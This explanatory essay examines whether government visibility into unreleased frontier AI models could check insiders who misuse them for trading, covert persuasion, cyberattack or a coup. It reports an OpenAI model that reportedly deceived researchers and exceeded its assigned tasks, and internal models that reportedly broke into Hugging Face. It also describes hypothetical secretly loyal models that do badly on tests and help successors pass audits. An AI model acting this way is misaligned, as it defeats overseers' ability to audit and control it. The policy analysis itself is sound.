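# Government visibility into unreleased AI models as a check on private power

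## What is an unreleased AI model, and who can see it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A small number of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and each has a new model running on its own computers well before the public can use it. During this period the model is unreleased. Staff test it, train it to refuse dangerous requests and look for ways to run it more cheaply. They also use it, mostly to write software and do AI research. If people outside the company don't know that the model exists, it is also undisclosed. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it about four months later, so during those months o3 was unreleased but publicly known.

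For a while, then, almost nobody outside the companies is watching the people who control the world's strongest AI systems. Much of the writing on this concerns theft and accidents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) also identifies a political danger, that a company or a few people in it could use such a model to accumulate power without anyone noticing. One proposed remedy is to give governments visibility into unreleased models. How well this works depends on what they can see.

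### The version inside and the version outside

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment, or internal use, as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes a system in internal use, which already works and does useful tasks but only for its developer, from one still in development. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that also includes publicly released models if staff run them with extra capabilities, broader access or weaker filters. The wider definition seems better for questions about power, because a government that tracked only unreleased models would miss a released model running with its restrictions off.

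The most obvious difference between inside and outside is capability. Staff have the newest model, and customers have an older one.

An unreleased model may also have fewer safeguards than a released one. Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse harmful requests and add filters. A helpful-only version lacks both and complies with whatever the user asks. Developers have good reasons to keep such a version, since a tester who wants to know how much a model could help with a biological weapon learns little if the model refuses to discuss it. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used a helpful-only version of its Claude Mythos Preview model to test how much it helped people with virology protocols, and used such versions again when testing for influence operations. Stix and colleagues describe experiments with helpful-only models as ordinary industry practice. Most developers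 therefore probably have a helpful-only version on their servers, for reasons regulators would not want to forbid.

A public chatbot cannot run code on its developer's servers, but Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system may read the company's private code, launch training runs and use other AI systems. They also note that some employees can rewrite the standing instructions that govern its behaviour. Delaney and colleagues add that such a system may have access to security controls, safety tests and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and all that a thief would need to copy it). A person who directs the system effectively has whatever access the company has given it.

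It is hard to establish how far any of this holds at a particular developer. Stix and colleagues called their account of weaker internal safeguards speculative because public evidence was lacking, and there is now at least one example to the contrary. OpenAI used its GPT-6.2 models internally under controls similar to the external ones, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the safety document OpenAI published with the models. This evidence still relies on OpenAI's description of its own practices.

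### How long models stay inside

The best-known figures come from developers' own publications, and they don't all measure the same interval. The figure for o3 comes from *Under the Radar*, a 2026 paper by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration.

| Model | Interval | From what to what | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 6 months | internal use and safety testing, up to the public launch in March 2023 | Delaney and colleagues |
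| Voice Engine (OpenAI, speech) | over a year | completion in late 2022 to public availability in early 2024 | Stix and colleagues |
| o3 (OpenAI) | about 4 months | announcement in December 2024 to release | America First Policy Institute |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | at least 3 weeks | outside testers' access to the launch in August 2025 | Delaney and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 6 weeks | internal availability on 24 February 2026 to announcement on 7 April | Delaney and colleagues |

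The Mythos Preview figure is too low for ordinary users, because on 7 April Anthropic gave the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic said it did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The GPT-5 figure is a minimum, since staff may have had the model before the outside testers did.

The America First Policy Institute also estimates that, as of early 2026, undisclosed models at the top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier in capability. It gives no method, and it is hard to see how outsiders could measure the capability of models they have not tested. The six-week figure for Mythos Preview makes the estimate plausible, but little else supports it.

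Delaney and colleagues think that the time developers keep a model internal before release has become shorter since GPT-4. The America First Policy Institute thinks that the gap in capability between developers' best models and those available to the public is probably widening, because developers now often give a strong model to selected partners before everyone else. Both claims can be true if models are improving faster, because six weeks in 2026 could then contain more progress than six months did in 2022.

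Companies may also keep models internal for commercial reasons. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a company whose model speeds up AI research has little incentive to sell that help to its rivals. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its proprietary data, that only its engineers could use. But companies can also make money by selling the best model on the market, and so far the large developers have mostly continued to sell theirs.

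### Models that may never come out

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was meant to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests it failed to follow instructions, took actions beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites *The New York Times* as reporting that the model fell short of OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the underlying network before the later stages of training, for further work.

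OpenAI soon released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats the company's explanation that it held back the earlier model because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. The public heard about the unreleased model because OpenAI cancelled a planned launch and reporters found out. A model whose developer never planned to launch it would not have come to light this way.

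Safe Superintelligence is close to being that developer. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with what its website calls "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms people at most kinds of intellectual work. Stix and colleagues infer that the company will probably keep everything it builds before then in-house. Investors have put in about $8 billion, according to a figure from *The Economist* cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) raised the prospect of a first model in August, but the company had not released one by late November. The America First Policy Institute states that the US government has no visibility into the company because it has never released a model. Officials may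 have spoken to it privately, but the usual outside signals are missing because it has no customers to complain and no product for researchers to examine.

Outsiders sometimes learn of internal models by accident. According to AI Frontiers, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models in July 2025.

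### Four ways of seeing in

For oversight, visibility means that someone outside the developer has reliable knowledge of the model. Outsiders can get this knowledge in several ways, each of which misses different things.

Written reports are the most common source of information about unreleased models. When developers release a major model, they publish a "system card", a long document on its tests and safeguards. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now call for some reporting on internal use as well. The developer writes the report and largely chooses what goes in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than seventy pages long, and its section on internal deployment takes up less than one page.

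A developer can also let outsiders test the model. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluation group, both tested GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI included their work in the system card. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI initially restricted GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. Testers can check for themselves what a model can do, but they have to know that it exists and they need the version that staff actually use, which may be the helpful-only one.

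Placing outside staff inside the company goes further. Kwon and Casper compare this to nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has on-site inspectors with live access to monitoring data. AI developers have begun to try something similar with "embedded evaluators". OpenAI has announced that it will allow them in "at least some form", as Mowshowitz puts it in *AI #197*. What these evaluators learn will depend on which rooms and systems the company opens to them.

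Finally, there are usage logs, which show who ran which model, when, with how much computing power and on what task. Developers have at least some of these. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes a study that used stored internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to forecast how the new model might misbehave. Governments could ask for the logs themselves or for totals. The America First Policy Institute suggests, as one option, monthly reports that would include the computing power used to run undisclosed models.

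### Capability and use

Most of what outsiders learn from these sources is about what a model can do. Exploitation depends on how someone uses the model, and its abilities are a poor guide to that. For example, a government tester can confirm in an afternoon that a model finds unknown flaws in software, but the test result would be the same whether engineers were using the model to repair their company's own products or to break into a competitor's network.

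A recent disclosure by OpenAI has the same limit. Its *People must remain in control of the future* explains why the company has begun to publish the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI treats it as the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. A government could use an honest series of these numbers to see how fast the company is advancing, but not to learn what tasks it had set its models. OpenAI concedes in the same piece that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers keep to comparable standards, so even a technically capable rival cannot see what happens inside another company.

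Knowing how a model is used is not enough either, because the significance of that use depends on what the model can do. A log entry showing that three people ran a model for a month on "strategy research" matters more if the model can outplan any human staff than if it only writes competent memos. An overseer would need to know both the use and the capability, and would first need to know that the model existed. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators currently cannot reliably determine any of this for themselves.

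### Who might misuse the model

The word "insider" covers anyone with privileged access, from a contractor to the chief executive, but the differences between these insiders matter for oversight.

The America First Policy Institute is mostly concerned with a single employee who misuses a model, for private gain or on behalf of a foreign state. Such misuse harms or at least embarrasses the company, which therefore has its own reasons to catch the person. Delaney and colleagues design their reporting scheme around cases like this. Developers would tell regulators how they vet staff, how many people have each level of access and how they monitor use. These details would go in a confidential annex so that they don't help future offenders. The scheme relies on management to compile the facts honestly, which it usually would when the threat is a lone employee.

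A company might itself be the wrongdoer, using an unreleased model as a matter of policy to gain an advantage it wants to hide. Hundreds of employees may know, and any of them might talk. But the people who set the policy control the logs and have authority over the security team and whoever writes the official report.

Stix and colleagues describe several patterns of access to an internal model. The whole staff may have it, or selected teams, or only a few people at the top, such as senior executives without the board, or the chief executive alone. If leaders with such narrow access used the model behind the company's back, few colleagues could notice. A government that asked the security team for its records might get a truthful answer that left out the use that mattered, because the team had never seen it.

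## How could insiders turn an unreleased model into power?

An executive with sole use of a strong model still needs a way to turn it into money, votes or force. Two reports from April 2025 try to work out how this could happen. Stix and colleagues look at internal deployment. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers an extreme outcome in which a small group or a single person uses AI to seize a state. Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that this would take AI far beyond anything that existed in 2025, with systems better than the top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, cyber offence and other work that helps in taking power. Insiders could do lesser things much sooner, and there is some evidence for these from 2026.

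### Three risk factors for a coup

Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup easier: AI workforces loyal to leaders, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to carry out his orders, officials to run his government, and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can obstruct him by refusing. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their consent. This would be most alarming in armies and governments, but it could begin inside an AI company. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows all legal instructions, even unethical ones. Some engineers want it to refuse the unethical ones, but management successfully argues that this would harm productivity.

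Building a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in a model to serve a particular person or group, might fall into that category. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive tells the company's obedient AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model helps build its successors and gives them the same loyalty. Eventually an army buys systems from this line. It tests them carefully but finds nothing, because models already loyal to the chief executive have helped them pass.

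Researchers have built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought concedes that the deception in today's models is basic and easy to discover, and thinks that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would currently take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. But it argues that both obstacles will shrink once AI does the technical work, and that auditors with weaker AI than the developer's might not find the hidden loyalty.

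Exclusive access, by contrast, doesn't depend on an army or a ministry adopting anything. Forethought expects access to narrow both between companies and within them. Fewer companies will be able to afford the largest models, and the first one to automate AI research could leave the others behind. Within a company, managers will have good safety reasons to keep the most dangerous capabilities from most employees. Executives may exempt themselves, arguing that restrictions slow them down or that monitoring creates legal liability. They can also assign more of the company's computing power to their own projects. Once AI does the research, the human researchers may not need access at all.

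A group in this position might be able to hide what it has. It could develop better models without involving other staff and instruct a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests.

For unreleased models, exclusive access is the most important of these dangers, since a developer has it by default until the model is released. It can also increase the others. For example, a chief executive with the best AI for research and hacking could insert loyalties that nobody else has the tools to detect. Forethought also counts heads of state and military officials among the main threats.

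### Progress without outward signs

Insiders would gain less from exclusive access if everyone could see how far ahead they were, but Stix and colleagues explain why outsiders might not see it. For the last decade, outsiders have been able to follow AI progress fairly well, partly because they could use released models and partly because large advances came with large purchases of hardware. A company that used its own models to do AI research might advance through better software alone, with each improved model doing the research for the next. The company would need little extra hardware, so anyone watching for new chips and data centres would see nothing unusual.

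They illustrate the possible speed with a short calculation about algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given level of performance. By the estimate they use, it improves threefold each year, so a developer can match this year's performance next year with a third of the computation. If efficiency starts at E₀ and grows by a factor of k each year, then after t years it is

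E(t) = E₀ × kᵗ

If using AI for research raises k from 3 to 9, the company can make what used to be a year's progress in six months, because 9ᵗ = 3 when t = ½.

Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress. But the gains multiply, so ninefold growth is only twice as fast as threefold growth. Tripling the rate would mean 27-fold growth, which would fit a year's progress into four months.

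By the same formula, a rival that started level and kept to the old pace would be six months behind after six months and a year behind after a year. Over six weeks, the time Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it, efficiency would rise by about 14% at the old pace and 29% at the new one. On these numbers, a company would have to keep its secret for much of a year to get far ahead. It would take less time if progress kept accelerating, which Stix and colleagues think is possible because each model would be better at research than the last.

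The ninefold figure is illustrative rather than measured, and cheaper training doesn't make a model more capable by any fixed amount. The calculation helps show how months of secrecy could matter, but it is not a forecast.

Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may intend to misuse it from the start, or they may begin with harmless tasks and gradually turn it to their own ends. Corporate wrongdoing usually requires subordinates, who write things down and can later testify. If the model does their work, there are fewer witnesses and fewer records. A company might also gain power without anyone intending it, if a government came to rely on its models for strategic operations.

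A coup scenario relies heavily on AI that does not exist, so it is a poor test of what oversight could do in the near future. The three hypothetical cases below, labelled A, B and C, rely less on such AI.

### Case A: trading on financial markets

A chief executive and two colleagues could reserve some of their company's computing power for a private project. They would have the unreleased model make forecasts from company filings, news and price data, then trade on those forecasts through an investment fund. The profits could fund chip purchases, lobbying or a political campaign.

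Insiders who trade with an unreleased model have an advantage because it forecasts better than the software other traders use. They also know things about the model itself, for example that it will make a rival's product obsolete or that its launch will be delayed. Anyone with this knowledge can profit from it without any help from AI.

The documented cases of staff trading all involve information. In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, he looked up confidential data in an internal company tool and then bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Prosecutors say he made about $1.2 million between October and December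 2025. The data came from "Year in Search", Google's annual list of the most popular searches, according to Fortune (2026). The case involves an AI developer's employee but no AI model. The charges are still allegations, and Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss them (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

A closer example comes from OpenAI, which fired an employee who, according to an internal message, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the message from Wired, and The Information also reported the firing. OpenAI has not disclosed who the employee was or what the bets were about.

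Other insiders may have bet on OpenAI's launches. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts. Some were bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 or Sora, its video model. In the 40 hours before OpenAI announced its web browser, bettors opened 13 accounts and used them to bet a combined $309,486 on the launch date. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the bettors worked at OpenAI or had a source there. If they did, they profited from knowing about unreleased products, not from using them.

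This sort of knowledge could be worth much more on the stock market. In October 2026 an investor sued Alphabet, Google's parent company, over its statements about Gemini 3.5 Pro. According to Varona's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* (2026), the suit claims that chief executive Sundar Pichai made the model seem on track while it was producing "disappointing training results". It covers people who acquired Alphabet securities between 19 May, when Pichai promised the model for June, and 16 July, when Bloomberg reported that it was months late (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing*, 2026). The suit is about misleading investors, not insider trading, and its allegations are untested. If they are true, some people at Google knew for weeks about a problem that investors would have paid to learn about.

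Case A would require very little cooperation. Someone has to allocate the computing power, but brokers and bankers can take part without knowing where the forecasts come from. However, trades leave records outside the company. According to *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026), people were already asking in December 2025 whether the Polymarket account belonged to a Google insider, about five months before prosecutors named a suspect.

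Trades based on a model's skill would be harder to recognise than bets placed just before an announcement. Nothing would connect them to a particular secret, and a fund that consistently does well might simply have good analysts. They would also be less clearly illegal. Prosecutors accuse Spagnuolo of misusing confidential information, whereas investment funds are supposed to forecast well from public data. The most useful evidence would be the developer's records of who ran the model and for what. Whether any unreleased model could beat professional traders by enough to matter remains conjecture.

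### Case B: covert political persuasion

A developer wants to defeat a bill that would regulate it. Its head of public affairs and a few engineers use a helpful-only version of the unreleased model to run many online accounts that appear to belong to ordinary voters. The accounts argue with people in the districts of undecided legislators.

There is strong evidence that AI can argue persuasively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship-level debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000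 bonuses.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews an earlier study, also led by Hackenburg, which likewise found that factual richness persuaded people more than model scale or tailoring messages to individuals did. That study found only small effects from tailoring, but Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

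An unreleased model may therefore add less to case B than expected. If persuasion depends mostly on producing many relevant facts quickly, public models can already do much of it. The insiders' main advantage would be freedom from the rules that customers face. A helpful-only version will not refuse, and the company's own staff are the ones who would normally catch a customer running such a campaign.

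It is also unclear how well the experimental results carry over to covert campaigns, so nobody can infer from them how many votes such a campaign would move. The experiments measured persuasion in text conversations with people who had agreed to take part, but a covert campaign has to get strangers to start talking to an account they don't know and continue long enough to change their minds.

Case B would need more helpers than case A, because somebody would have to create the social media accounts, pay for them and keep the companies from removing them. The campaign's messages would also be publicly visible, although they would not reveal who sent them. Social media companies would have registration and payment records, and the developer's logs would contain a large volume of political text.

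Insiders could also use the model more quietly, leaving almost no evidence outside the company. The head of public affairs could ask it which legislators to approach, what each of them wants and which clause of a bill to attack first. Forethought points out that there is no sharp line between some of the misuse it fears and legal activity such as lobbying, and in this case the two may be impossible to separate.

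### Case C: a private capacity for cyberattack

Suppose three people at a developer have an unreleased model that can find and exploit software flaws nobody else knows about. They could use it to read the correspondence of a competitor, a regulator or a senator, or they could keep the capability in reserve.

The best public evidence concerns Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up over previous frontier models. The evaluation included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

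The institute also had the model attack a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control, and the institute estimated that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month after Anthropic announced the model, the institute tested a newer version, which finished the simulation in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten attempts.

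These were simulations, and Quinn emphasises in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems. A regulator's email may or may not be well defended.

Part of case C has nevertheless already happened. For the six weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's staff had a model with roughly these abilities that the public could not use. This shows that insiders can have the opportunity, but it is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic abused it. A rival may also have had an equally strong model that it had not announced.

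Cyberattacks are the route that needs the fewest people. One person with access to the model and enough computing power might manage without help, and the victims do not have to cooperate or believe anything. Having the capability leaves no trace outside the company. Using it may leave signs in the victim's network, but these may not identify the attacker. The developer's logs could show what the insiders asked the model to do, but insiders with such a model may be able to break into the company's own systems and alter them.

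### Objections to the threat

In the trading cases, insiders misused, or allegedly misused, confidential information, and the experiments and simulations show what models can do. None of them shows an insider using an unreleased model to gain power. That remains conjecture, and there are reasons to think insiders would find it difficult.

Insiders' exclusive access to a model's capabilities may be brief, because no developer seems to stay far ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the frontier. In a review of the evidence on Mythos Preview, Epoch AI also reports the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that releasing GPT-5.5 caused no catastrophe.

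However, outsiders can measure the lag only behind models they can test. Anthropic had Mythos Preview to itself for six weeks, and adding that time turns a four-month lag into one of almost five and a half months. The lag would also matter more if progress were faster. At the ninefold pace in the calculation by Stix and colleagues, four months would bring as much progress as eight months used to. Forethought accepts that several equally capable companies would be safer than one, but thinks a serious risk would remain.

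Close rivals would limit insiders' power more in some cases than in others. In case A, other traders with similar models would compete away most of the profit. In case B, a rival's model would do little for voters who don't know that anyone is campaigning. In case C, defenders with an equally good model could find the same flaws, but they would have to repair them before the insiders attacked. Insiders with a lead of a few weeks would have plenty of time for a break-in that would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

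AI companies also have no armies, which is a good objection to the idea of a corporate coup but not to cases A, B and C. Forethought replies that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Insiders might take control of such a force by hacking the military's AI systems or by building secret loyalties into them in advance. Both methods require an army that has widely adopted autonomous weapons, and Forethought agrees that current systems are not autonomous or widespread enough.

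The company might instead make its own weapons. Forethought describes a scenario in which a developer has automated its entire workforce and owns factories and general-purpose robots, which it uses for ordinary business. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. The factories would be visible, and only their new purpose would be secret. But this scenario requires enormous advances in robotics as well as AI, and the government would have had years, or at least months, to notice the company acquiring so much industry.

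Those who run AI companies might seize power even if they don't set out to. Forethought suspects that many potential plotters would be opportunists, who would never plan a coup but might carry one out if they found they could. Stix and colleagues describe a similar drift. An executive might ask the model for help first with a difficult negotiation, then with a hostile journalist and then with an election, without ever deciding to seize power.

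Perhaps the best protection at present is that staff would refuse to help. People's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has often restrained leaders, and AI developers employ people who know how the models work and what they could do. They can object, resign or talk to a reporter. This protection is weakest in case C, where one person might be enough, and in case A, where three might be. It also depends on staff recognising misuse when they see it. Forethought notes that finding a software flaw to exploit looks much like finding one to repair, and that some misuse would be apparent only to someone who looked across many sessions with the model.

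Automation could remove the check that employees provide. If AI systems do the research, run the computers and review each other's work, a chief executive no longer has to persuade engineers to help, and there may be no engineers close enough to notice the plan. Stix and colleagues add that developers could train AI workers not to strike. In 2026 developers still need human researchers, so an executive with an elaborate plan would have to involve some of them or hide it from them.

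## Why might government visibility prevent this?

An executive who plans to misuse an unreleased model has to hide the plan from at least some of his staff. The case for government visibility is that he should have to hide it from the state too. Someone outside the developer would learn in time what the model can do or what insiders are doing with it, understand what this means, and act. Insiders who expect this will mostly hold back, so good oversight might rarely catch anyone.

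### From learning to acting

The people best placed to notice misuse now work for the developer. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company monitors its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting safety decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This monitoring is mainly meant to catch models that make mistakes or behave unsafely. It may not flag a model that competently does what the chief executive asked, and if it does, the people who respond are his colleagues. Government visibility would add reviewers who do not work for him.

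That reader also has to understand what the company reports. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs AI research at the University of Texas law school, argues that only people with access to enough computing power can do the research needed to hold developers accountable. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, says that oversight is getting harder as models get more powerful.

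Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays an Axios report, sourced to more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones. If so, an official who judges a report on internal use by what public chatbots can do will underestimate what insiders could be doing with the unreleased models.

How soon an overseer learns about an unreleased model depends on how often it checks. Six weeks of undisclosed internal use, as with Claude Mythos Preview, could begin and end between two quarterly reports. An annual audit could miss several generations of internal models while they were in use.

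Finally, somebody has to act on what the government learns. The heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, but the Associated Press reports that it is voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a stronger bill, but they will have to get it past Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry down.

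Monitoring also can deter insiders only if they know about it, though a secret programme might still catch a plotter. Open monitoring would probably be most effective at discouraging the opportunists Forethought describes.

### Do power grabs need secrecy?

All this assumes that exposure would hurt the insiders. The usual argument is that a power grab needs many people to cooperate or at least stand aside, and too many of them would resist if they knew what was happening.

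Stix and colleagues rely on this idea when they discuss coups. If a very capable model did most of the conspirators' work, fewer people would know about the plot and might reveal it. Governments' ignorance of internal models would also let the plotters act secretly and quickly. On this view, government visibility makes up for the loss of potential informers.

The premise holds up well in the three cases from the previous section, since each relies partly on secrecy. In case A, other traders would copy the strategy of trading on a model's forecasts if they knew about it. In case B, voters would presumably discount the opinions of accounts they knew to be a company's software. In case C, the targets of the cyberattack would repair the flaws if they knew about them.

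The argument for visibility is much weaker when the insiders do nothing illegal. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies with AI workforces could outcompete any human-based business in virtually any sector. A company could do this openly and promote it to investors, and officials with perfect visibility would see a successful business obeying the law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) makes a related point about existing market power. Ramzanali and Lenhart think rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but cannot deal with problems that start in search, cloud computing and app stores. They want a new expert agency to handle competition along with safety testing and transparency.

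Gradual gains in power are another difficulty. Stix and colleagues think that if a government came to rely on a company's internal model for advice, democratic institutions could slowly lose their place as the centre of decision-making. But officials would already know about the model because they would be using it, so at no point would anyone discover a plot.

The public might also find out and not mind. There is some evidence that voters do care about AI in general. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from the midterms in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. However, this finding combines AI with data centres, and a voter who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion about who uses an unreleased model.

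Visibility may also stop working as a check as automation makes insiders less dependent on other people. Stix and colleagues worry that AI companies could eventually make decisions faster than human regulators can investigate them. Exposure would then come too late for the public to stop what was happening. Visibility therefore seems most useful now, while insiders still depend on engineers, suppliers, customers and officials who could refuse to cooperate.

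### The arithmetic of deterrence

A simple calculation shows how much visibility could contribute. Suppose insiders gain G if their exploitation succeeds and suffer a penalty S if someone stops them. Let p be the chance that someone does. It is the product of three chances:

p = d × t × a

Here d is the chance that an overseer detects the exploitation, t is the chance that detection comes in time, and a is the chance that the overseer then acts effectively. To detect misuse, an overseer must recognise it in the records it receives, so an agency that receives 95% of the relevant records but recognises misuse in only half of them has a d of about 0.48.

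On average, exploitation pays when

(1 − p)G > pS

The two sides are equal when p = G/(G + S), so insiders who care only about the average result will hold back if p is higher than that.

The payoff is (1 − p)G − pS, so if G is 10 and S is 5, the break-even p is 10/15, or about 0.67. The table uses these values of G and S with several kinds of oversight. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | d | t | a | p | Average payoff to insiders |
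| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little visibility | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 9.63 |
| Good visibility | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.00 |
| Perfect visibility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Good visibility, fast and forceful overseer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.648 | 0.28 |
| Perfect visibility, fast and forceful overseer | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | −2.15 |
| Good visibility, overseer cannot act | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |

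Visibility mainly raises d, although frequent reports would also raise t. Going from little visibility to good visibility makes insiders eight times as likely to fail, but they would still expect to gain a lot from exploitation. If t and a are both 0.5, p cannot exceed 0.25 even with perfect detection. To deter insiders when p is 0.2, the penalty would have to be 40, four times the gain.

Better detection is decisive only when the overseer can already act quickly and forcefully. Raising d from 0.8 to 1 then turns a small expected profit into an expected loss. If a is zero, p is also zero, no matter how much the overseer sees.

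In practice, *a* might be slightly above zero for an agency without legal powers. If the agency can publish what it finds, employees may resign, customers may leave and prosecutors may investigate. If it must keep the reports confidential, *a* would be very close to zero.

The break-even p also depends on the size of the prize, G. If G is 1 and S is still 5, the break-even p is about 0.17, so the "good visibility" row in the table, with a p of 0.2, would deter. If G is 1,000, the break-even p is 0.995. Worse crimes carry heavier penalties, but there is a limit to what a court can do to one person, and control of a state may be worth almost any risk to someone who wants it. Oversight that deters an engineer from running a private trading scheme may therefore do little to deter a coup. The overseer would need the physical or technical means to stop a coup, because the threat of punishment would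 not be enough.

The formula is too pessimistic about some cases because it treats late detection as no detection. In the Google betting case, prosecutors brought charges months after the alleged bets and can still seek punishment. The same would probably be true of Case A. Late detection would be worth much less against a successful coup, because the winners would control the prosecutors.

It also assumes that insiders estimate the odds sensibly. A chief executive who believes he is cleverer than any regulator will act on his own estimate of p, even if it is wrong.

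### Advocates worried about private power

People who want more visibility fear different things. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, published after the break-in, distinguishes the danger that people with privileged access could misuse an unrestricted model from the danger that a model could cause harm with no malicious person involved.

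Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy writer, made an early case for transparency in TIME in 2024. Their article, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier ai development*, proposes that developers publish their safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model will follow its intended goals or at least not cause a catastrophe. The public versions could be redacted, since safety cases would cover internal models. They also argue that the public has a basic democratic right to know what goals and principles developers train powerful models to follow.

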